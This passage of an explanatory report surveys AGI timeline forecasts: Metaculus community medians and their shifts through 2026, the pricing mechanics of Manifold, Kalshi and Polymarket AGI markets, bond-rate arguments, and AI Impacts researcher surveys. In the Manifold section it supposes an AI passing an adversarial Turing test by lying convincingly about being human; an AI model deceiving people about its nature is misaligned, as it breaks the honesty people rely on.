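| Solve at least 90 per cent of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, at the first attempt | Probably within reach of current models |

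In an adversarial Turing test, the judges are told to ask hard questions and do their best to expose the machine. Two hours gives them time to revisit earlier answers, look for contradictions and try many kinds of task. One success is enough, provided the Metaculus administrators think the test was well designed.

A single demonstration is also enough for the model car. The system may use any suitable robot body, so its developers don't have to design a new one. It still has to pick up, align and join many small parts, which is very different from answering questions about them.

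Metaculus has already resolved a separate question on the multiple-choice test, *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields* (isinlor, 2020). The answer was 20 June 2025, and the median prediction from 91 forecasters was 18 August 2025. It is less clear whether AI has passed the programming test, because developers now mostly report results on newer coding tests. Settling this may only require running a current model on the old problems. Barnett's question therefore remains open mainly because of the long Turing test and the model car.

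### How the medians have moved

The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* records the large changes up to 2023. Later figures come from Metaculus and copies of its pages on Longterm Wiki. Dates in brackets are quartiles. Forecaster numbers from October 2025 on are rounded to the nearest hundred.

| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | Forecasters | General AI | Forecasters | Source |
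|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2051 | – | – | – | The Decoder |
| 2022 | – | – | Mid-2057 | – | The Decoder |
| 2023 | Jan 2026 | – | Oct 2031 | – | The Decoder |
| Feb 2025 | – | – | 4 Apr 2030 (Oct 2026 – Apr 2038) | 1,499 | Metaculus |
| June 2025 | 7 Feb 2027 (Nov 2025 – Dec 2029) | 1,645 | – | – | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 (Dec 2025 – May 2030) | 1,663 | – | – | Metaculus |
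| Sept 2025 | 16 Apr 2027 (Jan 2026 – May 2030) | 1,675 | – | – | Metaculus |
| 13 Oct 2025 | 15 Aug 2027 (Mar 2026 – Mar 2031) | 1,700 | Oct 2033 | 1,800 | Metaculus |
| 30 Oct 2025 | 17 Oct 2027 | 1,700 | June 2033 (Oct 2028 – June 2045) | 1,800 | Metaculus |
| 26 Feb 2026 | – | – | Apr 2033 | 1,800 | Longterm Wiki |
| 20 Mar 2026 | 11 Apr 2028 | 1,700 | Aug 2032 | 1,800 | Longterm Wiki |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 (Nov 2026 – Mar 2032) | 1,700 | Feb 2033 (Mar 2029 – June 2041) | 1,900 | Metaculus |
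| July 2026 | 3 Sept 2027 (Sept 2026 – Nov 2029) | 1,800 | 8 Nov 2030 (Mar 2028 – Oct 2036) | 1,900 | Metaculus |
| Nov 2026 | – | – | 15 Apr 2030 | 1,900 | Metaculus |

The median forecast date for general AI is now almost exactly what it was in February 2025, after moving as far out as late 2033. Because 21 months have passed, the expected wait has fallen from a little over five years to about three years and five months.

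The middle half of the general AI forecast has also narrowed. It covered 11 and a half years in February 2025, nearly 17 in October 2025 and about eight and a half in July 2026. By October 2025, members had moved to later dates and become less sure of them.

### What moved them

The forecasts changed most before 2024. The median for general AI fell by about 26 years between 2022 and 2023, and the median for weakly general AI fell by about 25 years between early 2020 and 2023. Several AI developments surprised members during that time. In spring 2022, Google presented PaLM, a language model that could explain jokes and solve multi-step word problems. DeepMind followed with Gato, a single network that could chat, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. ChatGPT came out that November, and GPT-4 came out in March 2023.

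Some of these systems were directly relevant to the Metaculus criteria. Gato was an early example of the kind of unified system that both questions require, and GPT-4 did well on the SAT. A member could therefore have moved to an earlier date simply because models were passing individual tests, without changing their view of AI in general.

The Metaculus medians moved later in 2025. FutureSearch, a company that works on AI forecasting, compared the published dates of well-known forecasters and found a similar trend. Daniel Kokotajlo, his *AI 2027* co-author Eli Lifland, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, all moved their dates later between 2025 and 2026. Of the forecasters compared, only Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours moved his date earlier during 2025.

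Metaculus's median date for weakly general AI was 2 May 2027 in July 2025 and 16 April 2027 in September, slightly earlier despite OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August. Between September and the end of October, the median date became six months later. Commentators often blame the shift to later forecasts on GPT-5's disappointing reception, but these figures give that explanation little support, at least for weakly general AI.

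Part of the lengthening may have happened without any bad news about AI progress. A member might think that, as long as nobody has passed the tests, there is about a 3 per cent chance each month that somebody will. The median of that forecast is always about two years away. If nobody passes them for eight months, the median date moves eight months later, even though the member still expects the same rate of progress. The median for weakly general AI behaved much like this between 30 October 2025 and June 2026, staying about two years ahead.

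The same reasoning can't explain the change in the general AI forecast. Its median moved three and a half years later in the eight months from February to October 2025, so members must have become more pessimistic about something. The weakly general AI forecast moved much less over the summer and autumn, so the most likely source of this pessimism is the tests that only general AI has to pass, especially the robotics test. Members may also have doubted that progress on language would carry over to a two-hour interrogation.

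Forecasts changed direction again in 2026. FutureSearch reported that everyone in its comparison who updated between January and April had moved to an earlier date. Metaculus moved more slowly and less consistently. Its median for general AI went from April 2033 to August 2032 within a month in early spring, but in June it was February 2033. By late July it had moved more than two years earlier.

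Members also discussed the weakly general AI question more at that point, adding 25 comments between 20 March and June and another 65 by late July. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* had shifted to earlier dates around the same time, citing AI companies' revenue and reports from Anthropic staff that AI was making them several times faster at coding. Metaculus members had access to the same evidence, but that does not show that it changed their forecasts.

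Metaculus's "key factors" lists give a more direct clue for the autumn. Members can add factors to a question and vote on how strong they are. In November 2026, the list for the general AI question included a 10 November post from the AI Futures Project titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", labelled as a factor that "hastens" the date.

In February 2026 the factor with the most votes, 83, was a Chinese war with Taiwan, followed by strong American regulation of AI companies with 50. The list marked both of these, and a loss of funding for AI companies, as making general AI arrive earlier, and marked reliable AI agents as making it arrive later. These labels appear to be reversed, so the votes are a better guide to which subjects members consider important than to whether members think each one would speed up or delay general AI.

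### The robotics test and the old benchmarks

The robotics test probably makes the forecast date for general AI much later. In October 2025 the two medians were about five years and eight months apart. By July 2026 the gap had shrunk to a little over three years, which was still most of the time left until the median date for general AI. The longer Turing test must also explain some of the gap, but the medians don't show how much.

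Barnett's criteria can reasonably be defended because many human jobs involve hands, and a system that could not assemble a kit would clearly fall short of people. Readers who care only about thinking can use the weakly general AI question. But as 80,000 Hours points out, if robots lag well behind AI that does office work, his criteria could be met too late to be a useful warning.

Other people think the same criteria are too easy. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the concern that a rigid system, unable to develop any truly new ability for itself, might still pass. Traders put the chance of "yes" at 76 per cent, but there were only seven of them, and the market's creator will decide the result by personal judgement.

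The benchmarks in the weakly general AI question are outdated. In 2020, no single AI system was close to passing all four tests, which covered language, common sense, mathematics and learning by trial and error. Models have since caught up on the first three. The forecast now depends largely on when a general-purpose system will be able to explore 24 rooms of an old video game, and on when someone will demonstrate it, which AI companies have no commercial reason to do.

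Metaculus could replace the tests with harder ones, but the medians from before and after the change would be forecasts of different events, and the six-year record would lose most of its value. The "unified" rule also helps keep the question a test of general ability, because a system that can talk, reason, do mathematics and learn a game from its screen could probably do many other things, though this argument was stronger in 2020 than it is now. The date for weakly general AI is currently a poor guide to when AI will be able to do most people's work, which is what many readers assume it means.

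### Old forecasts and self-selected forecasters

Metaculus forecasts stand until the forecaster changes them, so an AGI question with 1,900 forecasters includes many forecasts from people who have not looked at it for years. Some may predate ChatGPT. Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* describes a button that partly addresses this by resubmitting an old forecast as a new one. Metaculus expects the button to improve the combined forecast, but members have little reason to press it because doing so does not affect their own scores.

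Recency weighting deals with most of the problem. If the newest 60 forecasts carry half the weight, those of members who left in 2021 carry almost none. But the headline median then depends on far fewer people than the total number of forecasters. Between June and September 2025, only 30 new members forecast on weakly general AI. A burst of visitors after a striking news story could move the median by months or years, even if most of the 1,900 forecasters saw no reason to change their minds. This may partly explain the drop of more than two years between June and July 2026, since members who had just changed their minds were the most likely to submit forecasts.

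Nobody selects Metaculus's members, so people who expect AI to have major effects soon may be more likely to join and to forecast on AGI. Metaculus lists AI among its main subjects, along with effective altruism, a movement with a long-standing interest in the risks of AI. Aguirre also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on those risks. Metaculus says that a crowd's errors balance out only if its members are not all biased in the same way.

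*Metaculus and medians* relays another complaint, from a friend of its writer, that members can't size their bets. In a market, someone who knows a subject well can bet a large sum, but on Metaculus someone making things up counts as much as an expert. For example, the friend was confident that the forecast on a 2021 question about the collapse of Tether, a digital currency, was far too high, but could only add one ordinary vote.

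One vote per person also has the advantage that a single absurd answer hardly changes the median, whereas a reckless trader with plenty of money can move a market a long way. Metaculus used to publish a second combined forecast, the Metaculus Prediction, that gave more weight to members with better records. The weighting made almost no difference on questions that resolved in 2021, where the Metaculus Prediction had a Brier score of 0.107, against 0.108 for the ordinary community prediction. Metaculus retired the method in November 2024.

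The crowd also beat 99.5 per cent of entrants in a large yearly forecasting contest in 2023 and 97.7 per cent in 2024. But the contest's questions were short-term and covered many subjects, and a shared bias about AGI could go uncorrected for years.

### Weak rewards for distant dates

Metaculus averages a forecast's score over every moment from a question's opening to its scheduled close. If the question resolves early, the remaining time counts as zero. This keeps the scoring fair on questions that can resolve "yes" early but "no" only at the end, but it removes nearly all of the reward on the AGI questions.

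The weakly general AI question opened in January 2020 and closes on 1 January 2200. If it resolved on its July 2026 median date, fewer than eight of those 180 years would count toward a member's score. The best possible score on a question of this type is 183 points, so each year of perfect forecasting earns about one point, and even a member who forecast perfectly from the first day would finish with fewer than eight. The median score on such questions across the site is 14.

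Small rewards do not push members toward any particular date, because an honest forecast still has the best expected score. Metaculus also argues that members mainly want to be right and to contribute to something useful, and AGI forecasts get far more public attention than most. But members who want to climb the leaderboard will do better by working on questions that close next month. This probably makes AGI forecasts less careful and slower to update, which is consistent with the Metaculus median lagging behind individual forecasters in the first half of 2026.

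## Manifold, Kalshi, Polymarket and financial markets

People can stake different amounts in a prediction market, unlike on Metaculus, so the price depends on how much each side will risk. Kalshi and Polymarket take real money for bets on AGI, while Manifold uses a play currency called mana. Bond markets also provide an indirect forecast of AI timelines, because investors who expect very fast economic growth should demand higher interest rates.

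### How a price becomes a probability

A "yes" share pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. In an example from Manifold's *FAQ*, a share costs 50 cents and the true chance is 60 per cent, so a buyer gains 10 cents on average. Buyers push the price up until it reaches about 60 cents, so the price can serve as a probability. This assumes that well-informed traders have enough money to move the price. It also assumes that they lose nothing by waiting for the payout, which is far from true for AGI.

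On Kalshi and Polymarket, traders deal with one another by posting offers to buy or sell at stated prices. Manifold has such offers too, but it also has an automated market maker, a program that always stands ready to trade. Manifold's *Maniswap* describes it as a modified version of Uniswap, which people use to exchange cryptocurrencies. Under Uniswap's basic rule, a pool holds Y "yes" shares and N "no" shares, every trade has to leave Y × N unchanged, and the probability is

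N / (Y + N)

Suppose the pool starts with 100 shares of each kind, which gives a probability of 50 per cent. A trader spends 50 mana on 50 pairs of "yes" and "no" shares, then swaps the "no" shares for more "yes" shares from the pool. The pool now has 150 "no" shares, so it must keep 10,000 / 150, or about 67, "yes" shares. The trader ends up with 83 "yes" shares, and the probability has risen to 69 per cent. If the pool had started with 1,000 shares of each kind, the same bet would have raised the probability only to 52 per cent. A probability from a small market may therefore reflect one person's bet.

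New Manifold users receive 1,000 mana and can buy more, but they can't cash it out. Manifold tried cash prizes but had returned to play money by March 2025. The company argues that traders care about prestige and getting better at forecasting. Anyone can create a market, and the creator normally decides how it resolves, although moderators can overrule them.

### Manifold's AGI markets

About 1,100 people have traded on Manifold's *AGI When?*, which resolves to the year when an AI can pass a high-quality, adversarial Turing test. The criteria are officially still a draft. They refer traders to Barnett's Metaculus question and to a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor over whether a machine will pass such a test by 2029.

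An AI can pass the test only by lying convincingly about being human, and AI companies train their models not to do that. One trader sold their position for this reason, arguing that somebody would have to build a deceptive model and bother to organise the test, which might not happen until years after AI was able to pass. Kurzweil or Kapor might concede their bet before then, which could settle the matter without a test.

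The number at the top of the page is an "expected" year. It was 2031 in April 2025, 2034 in May 2025, and 2036 and 2038 in two readings from March 2026. An undated reading, probably from before February 2026, was 2046.

This figure is a mean, which Manifold calculates by multiplying each year by its probability and adding up the results. When the page displayed 2031, a trader noticed that the years 2025 to 2029 together had 62 per cent of the probability, so the median was 2029 or earlier. The Information reported around the end of 2025 that Manifold traders thought AGI was equally likely to come before or after 2036. If that date came from *AGI When?*, it was a mean, and the year with even odds was earlier.

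The market closes in 2050, and its last option, 2049, also covers any later date. Suppose traders put 65 per cent on 2029 and 35 per cent on the last option. The page would show 2036, a year that none of them considered likely. The market also counts every later date as 2049, so if the people betting on that option expected AGI around 2080 on average, the true mean would be about 2047. Because the last option is so far from the others, each percentage point that moves from 2029 to 2049 adds more than two months to the expected year, which may help explain why it fluctuates.

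Manifold also has yes-or-no markets on AGI before particular years. In spring 2026, *Will we get AGI before 2028?* stood at 15 per cent with 305 traders, and *Will we get AGI before 2029?* stood at 29 per cent with 249. The markets define AGI as AI that can learn, reason and solve many different kinds of problem about as flexibly as a person. For a yes, somebody also has to announce it publicly before the deadline.

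Early in 2025 the same two markets had been at 47 and 57 per cent. Some of the fall was due simply to time passing. Traders had given AGI a 14 per cent chance of arriving before 2026, and when it did not arrive, the probabilities should have become (47 − 14) / 86, or 38 per cent, and (57 − 14) / 86, or 50 per cent. The actual prices fell much further, so traders had become more doubtful that AGI would arrive in the next few years, like the Metaculus members who moved their forecasts to later dates during 2025.

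A change in the rules may also have contributed. The series' creator deleted their account, and in November 2025 a moderator tied the series' results to another Manifold market on the specific year of AGI. If that market resolves "no" for a year and all earlier years, so does the corresponding market in the series. If it resolves "yes", the moderators will examine the details. Traders who had bought shares under the original description therefore ended up with a slightly different bet.

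Manifold's *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* uses a more exact definition, based on a test battery proposed by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. The tests compare AI with a well-educated adult in ten equally weighted areas, such as memory, reasoning and speed. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 58. To count as AGI, a system must score more than 95 per cent and be available to outside customers. In October 2025 the market's prices implied a median release date between 2030 and 2032, but it had only 11 traders.

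### Betting on an announcement

The real-money contracts mostly avoid defining AGI. Polymarket's rules, which the website ClearMarket reproduces in *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, require OpenAI or an official representative to announce that it has created AGI. Kalshi has a similar contract, which the cryptocurrency wallet Solflare lists as *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, and a broader one that covers any company, *When will any company achieve AGI?*

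The broader contract requires the company to state outright that it has achieved AGI. "AGI-like" or "near-AGI" is not enough. The company must also be real and known to at least two major business news outlets. A struggling firm could settle the contract with a press release, because nobody has to test the system.

| Event | Date of reading | Before 2027 | Before 2028 | Before 2029 | Before 2030 | Before 2031 | Source |
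|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI exists and has been announced | Apr–May 2026 | – | 15% | 29% | – | – | Manifold |
| AI scores above 95% on Hendrycks's tests | Oct 2025 | 19% | 26% | 35% | 42% | – | Manifold |
| OpenAI announces AGI (Kalshi) | Apr 2026 | 15% | 26% | – | 44% | – | Solflare |
| OpenAI announces AGI (Polymarket) | June 2026 | 12% | – | – | – | – | ClearMarket |
| Any company announces AGI (Kalshi) | June 2026 | – | – | 64% | 71% | 73% | Solflare |

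Traders put the chance that some company would announce AGI before 2029 at 64 per cent, more than twice the chance that Manifold traders gave to AGI itself. The estimates are about two months apart and come from different groups, but much of the gap probably reflects announcements that Manifold's moderators would not accept. These prices predate the Metaculus medians' shift to earlier dates in the summer of 2026.

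A company could also have AGI and not announce it. In early 2025, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft said that Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, which the two companies had reportedly defined as a system able to generate $100 billion in profit. An announcement could therefore have legal and financial consequences unrelated to the system's abilities. These prediction market contracts mainly measure how companies will choose to use the word "AGI", which still matters to investors and to the public debate.

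The people who know most about a coming announcement are not supposed to trade on it. Kalshi's rules for the broader contract exclude anyone with material nonpublic information, and The Information reported that companies were trying to stop employees from betting on what they knew from work. These restrictions are fairer to other traders, but they keep some of the best information out of the price.

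In early 2025, Polymarket traders put the chance that OpenAI would announce AGI that year at 27 per cent, and Kalshi traders put it at 24 per cent. OpenAI made no such announcement. According to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025*, about 1,000 people traded $358,000 worth of the Polymarket contract, and the final "yes" shares sold for a tenth of a cent. By early June 2026, Polymarket's contract for 2026 had attracted only $78,000, so a single wealthy trader could have moved its price substantially.

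### The cost of waiting

Suppose a trader thinks a contract is 90 per cent likely to pay 1 in ten years and could earn 5 per cent a year on the money elsewhere. A payment of 1 in ten years is worth 1 / 1.05¹⁰, or 0.61, today, so the contract is worth 0.9 × 0.61, or about 0.55. The trader would not buy it at 0.60, despite thinking the probability is much higher than 60 per cent.

The same trader values a "no" share at 0.1 × 0.61, or 0.06, and would bet against the event only if the "yes" price were above 0.94. They have no reason to trade at any price between 0.55 and 0.94. This range is just as wide whatever probability the trader assigns to the event.

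| Trader's belief | Buys "yes" below | Buys "no" above |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 55% | 94% |
| 50% | 31% | 69% |
| 10% | 6% | 45% |

*Problems with Manifold's Loan System* explains that locking up traders' money pulls prices toward 50 per cent, because both sides pay in full at the start. Contracts on likely events become too cheap and those on unlikely events too expensive. In a series of AGI contracts, prices would tend to be too high for early years and too low for distant ones, making the forecast look more spread out than traders' beliefs. *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* (2024) attributes the 30 per cent chance that a Manifold market once showed of AI wiping out humanity before 2030 to locked-up money.

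Traders don't have to hold their shares until the market resolves. Someone who buys at 55 per cent can sell at 70 a month later if other people change their minds, which makes long contracts more attractive than they look in the table. But the profit then depends on guessing what other traders will soon believe.

Kalshi and Polymarket pay interest on some positions to help make up for the returns traders miss while their money is tied up. A safe rate of interest compensates people who would otherwise keep their money in a savings account, but not those who expected to earn more from shares or quicker bets.

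Manifold's older remedy is to lend traders their stakes back. Under the system that *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* analyses, a trader received an interest-free loan of 1 per cent of the remaining stake each day and repaid the total when the market resolved. The essay gives the example of a very impatient trader, who values mana 1 per cent less for each day of delay and bets 100 mana on a fair coin that pays off in a week. The bet is worth −6.8 mana to this trader without loans, −6.6 with them and −0.07 if Manifold instead pays 1 per cent interest a day. The essay concludes that interest works much better than loans.

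Loans help far more with long bets, though. Suppose a trader who could earn 5 per cent a year elsewhere places a fair 100-mana bet that lasts ten years. Waiting costs the trader about 39 mana without loans but only 1 to 2 mana with them, because 97 per cent of the stake comes back in the first year. If every trader could borrow like this without limit, most of the distortion in Manifold's AGI markets would disappear.

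Manifold now caps a trader's loans on any one market at 5 per cent of their equity (the value of their positions minus their loans), and total loans at 100 per cent of equity for users on the free plan. Once traders reach the total cap, any mana they put into a long bet is again unavailable for quicker ones. In the comments on Manifold's *New financial system* (2026), one user described finding a return of over 5 per cent on a three-year market but having no mana left to invest.

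That January, Manifold also tried paying 5 per cent annual interest on open positions. It soon stopped, partly because users were creating fake markets to collect the interest. Loans and interest also cannot force a wealthy trader to correct a price. *Manifold Markets isn't very good* complains that a few very rich accounts have held some long-term AI markets at the prices they want, even though they will almost certainly lose mana.

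### When the payout may not matter

AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Prediction Markets* points out that a market can't reward people for correctly forecasting something that prevents the payout, such as AGI leading to human extinction. If AGI instead makes everyone rich, a few hundred extra dollars will matter much less than they do now.

AGI markets will be biased toward later dates if many of their traders think AGI could make money useless. Suppose a trader thinks AGI is 60 per cent likely by 2030 and that money would become useless in half of those cases. A "yes" share then has a 30 per cent chance of paying out money that is still useful, and a "no" share has a 40 per cent chance. The trader will buy "yes" only below 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.40), or about 43 per cent. At any higher price "no" is the better purchase, even though the trader expects AGI by 2030.

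Play-money markets may be less distorted by the prospect that AI will create so much wealth that winnings matter little, since Manifold traders compete for status and might still enjoy having been right. Play money doesn't correct for the risk of extinction, because no trader would be alive to enjoy a correct forecast.

### Combining the forecasts

The forecasting group Goodheart Labs runs a dashboard that combines forecasts from Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi into a single AGI date. Averaging usually improves forecasts when people make different mistakes about the same event. But these forecasts are about different events. Much of the disagreement between them therefore comes from definitions and would remain even if every forecaster were perfectly informed.

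A simple average shows the difficulty of combining these forecasts. The July 2026 Metaculus medians were September 2027 for weakly general AI and November 2030 for general AI, and *AGI When?* showed 2036 in March 2026. Their average is around the middle of 2031, which isn't a forecast of any particular event. If an AI then mastered Montezuma's Revenge and settled the weakly general AI question, dropping that question would move the average nearly two years later, to 2033, even though AI had progressed.

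Adding announcement contracts creates the opposite risk, because a boastful chief executive could make the combined date earlier without any change in the technology. A single date also hides the gap between the separate dates, which shows roughly how long forecasters expect it to take to get from an easy milestone to a hard one.

### What interest rates imply about AI

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish infer a forecast of transformative AI from real interest rates (rates after inflation), which are set in a much larger market. People who expect to be far richer in 20 years have less reason to save now, and people who expect to be dead have less reason still. Either belief should lead people to spend or borrow more today, which would raise interest rates. But real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low at the time, so Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely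 within that period or markets were badly underestimating it.

The standard formula behind the argument, which Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, apply to both good and bad outcomes, is roughly

real interest rate = ρ + θ × g

where ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth of consumption, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 1 per cent, θ at 1 and growth of 2 per cent, the real rate is 3 per cent. With growth of 30 per cent, it is 31 per cent. A yearly risk of extinction adds to ρ, so a 2 per cent risk raises the rate by about two points.

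Investors who think AI might transform the economy would raise rates much less. Suppose a bond comes due in T years, and there is a probability p that AI will by then have made its payout almost worthless to its owner. Suppose also that the economy otherwise carries on as usual. The bond then loses about a fraction p of its value today, which adds about −ln(1 − p) / T to the interest rate.

| Chance that AI makes the payout almost worthless | Added to a 10-year rate | Added to a 30-year rate |
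|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23 points | 7.7 points |

Low 30-year rates are therefore strong evidence that investors are not confident of such a change, but only weak evidence that they rule it out. Ten-year rates are better evidence of whether investors share forecasts of AGI around 2030. In 2025 the real rate on ten-year American government bonds was only about 2 per cent, and it would probably have been higher if investors had seen a 50 per cent chance of explosive growth or extinction in the following decade. Investors may doubt that AGI is close, or they may expect it to arrive without changing the economy that much.

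A bond trader who expects rates to rise also has an advantage over someone holding an AGI contract. The trader can bet against long-term bonds and profit as soon as other investors agree, possibly years before AI transforms anything. This makes it harder to argue that rates are low because nobody could profit from correcting them.

The argument from growth depends on what people will be able to buy. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can mean better or entirely new goods as well as more of the same ones. If AI leads to treatments that add decades of healthy life, a dollar might be worth more to its owner in 2040 than today, so people would save more, which would push interest rates down.

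Critics also dispute the extinction half of the argument. Some doubt that people who expected disaster would spend much more. They might instead plan for the chance that they survive, even if they thought survival unlikely. Interest rates could also look ordinary if investors saw some chance of explosive growth and some chance of decades of stagnation, because the first would push rates up and the second would push them down.

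*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, 2025) examines US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds also fell, so lower expected inflation can't fully explain the drop.

In the standard model, this means the releases made investors expect slower growth in consumption or think extreme outcomes, good or bad, were less likely. Investors may have hoped for more from the new models than they got. But the standard model treats the whole population as one average consumer. If most of the gains from AI go to the owners of companies, workers who fear for their jobs may save more after an impressive release, and yields would fall even though investors expected faster growth. There were also few major releases in those two years, and other economic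 news moved bonds in the same weeks.

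## Surveys of AI researchers and panels of forecasters

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus or trade on Manifold, but the organisers of surveys and panels choose whom to ask. They can therefore find out what a particular group thinks, provided that enough of its members answer. AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish on AI four times since 2016. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. In the 2023 survey, the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. In 2026, the panel's experts gave 2050 as their median year for AGI. These dates are close, but the questions differ in what AI has to do and in what the organisers told people to assume.

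### Four surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences to take its survey. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. The questions were nearly identical each time, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so changes in the answers should mostly reflect changes in researchers' views.

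The last two columns of the table show when the combined forecast reaches a 50 per cent chance. AI Impacts asks separately about full automation of labour, which means that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
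| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The HLMI date barely changed between 2016 and 2022, but six years had passed, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to about 37. (*2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), an early report on the second survey, gives the date as 2059.) One would expect a stable date if AI were progressing about as fast as researchers had predicted. Over the next 16 months or less, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, the date moved 13 years earlier.

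*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that researchers from the four added venues had similar opinions to those from the original two, so surveying more venues does not explain the change. The date for a 10 per cent chance of HLMI moved less, from 2029 to 2027.

Forecasts for individual tasks also moved less. AI Impacts asked when a well-funded AI company would be able to build a system within a year, if it chose to, for each of 39 tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website from scratch. For the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for a 50 per cent chance of feasibility moved one year earlier on average, though it moved later for 11 of them. Researchers expected most of these tasks to be feasible within ten years, so a one-year change was fairly small, whereas the expected wait for HLMI fell by about a third.

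AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in 2026. Its summary, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes advanced AI as "sooner than we thought" but gives no year for HLMI. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues still used 2047 as the latest figure from a large survey of experts. Researchers gave that estimate in October 2023, more than three years ago.

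### Turning the answers into one date

In 2023, 1,714 researchers answered the HLMI question. AI Impacts asked about half of them how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. It asked the others how likely HLMI was within each of three fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years.

In 2023, researchers asked to name years put a 50 per cent chance at 2040, 17 years away, while those asked to name probabilities for fixed periods put it at 2057, 34 years away. A person with a settled forecast would give the same date under either wording. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups. Researchers given fixed periods also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022. This difference in wording cannot explain why the forecast moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, because even the fixed-period group's 34 years was shorter than the 37 years both groups together gave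 in 2022.

Grace and colleagues combined the answers by fitting a smooth curve, known as a gamma distribution, to each person's three points and then averaging the curves. A gamma curve eventually rises to 100 per cent, so it cannot represent the view of a researcher who thinks HLMI might never arrive.

The curves also supply dates that some respondents never gave. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of HLMI at 5 per cent within 10 years, 10 per cent within 20 and 30 per cent within 50. The researcher gave no date for a 50 per cent chance, but a curve fitted to these answers reaches 50 per cent after roughly 90 years. A different type of curve could fit the answers about equally well and give a different date. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement.

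The 2016 survey's median forecast for full automation of labour depends on how it is calculated. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median answer for a 50 per cent chance was 100 years, while the combined curve reached 50 per cent in 2136, 120 years after the survey.

### Every task or every occupation

Wording affects the forecasts most when AI Impacts asks about occupations instead of tasks. In 2023 it asked 774 researchers about full automation of labour, and their combined forecast reached a 50 per cent chance in 2116, 69 years after the date for HLMI. The gap was 75 years in the 2016 survey and 104 years in the 2022 survey.

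The researchers' forecasts also put full automation of labour later than HLMI, which is the wrong order. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every occupation too, and full automation should become possible no later than HLMI. AI Impacts assigned topics at random, so the two groups of researchers should have had similar views before they read the questions.

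Adoption should not explain the gap either. The definition of full automation of labour and the HLMI question both told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", although Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment. Some respondents may have thought about adoption anyway.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but they mention two differences between the questions. One is that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption. This assumption would have to matter a great deal to explain the 69-year gap. For example, if researchers thought full automation was 50 per cent likely by 2047 without a disruption but only 20 per cent likely overall, they would have to expect disruption to prevent it in three out of five cases where it would otherwise have happened.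 Few AI researchers are likely to be that pessimistic about the next few decades of science.

The two questions also differed in what people had to think about first. Researchers asked about full automation first predicted when AI would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. AI Impacts then asked them to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, so they had a difficult example in mind when they reached the main question. Researchers who got the HLMI question had only the words "every task", which are easy to agree to without thinking of a specific job such as plumbing.

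This suggests that many AI researchers have no settled date in mind and work one out when asked. If so, 2047 represents their opinion no better than 2116 does. *2022 AI expert survey results* acknowledged that its HLMI date was biased because it left out the answers about occupations, but news reports rarely mention the later date.

AI Impacts also estimated the date less directly, by asking researchers how far their own area of AI had advanced toward human level since they began working in it. An area that had covered a third of the distance in ten years would be projected to reach human level in another 20. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years, much closer to the forecast for HLMI than to the one for full automation. But each projection covers a single area, such as computer vision, and the slowest area could take much longer. The calculation also assumes steady progress, although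 60 per cent of respondents said their area had moved faster in the second half of their time in it.

Changes between surveys are easier to interpret than the dates, because the wording of the questions stays the same. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for HLMI moved one year earlier and the date for full automation moved 28 years later. Between 2022 and 2023, both moved earlier, HLMI by 13 years and full automation by 48. The surveys are therefore good evidence that, after ChatGPT's release, researchers came to expect human-level AI sooner, but they provide no clear evidence of a change in the six years before.

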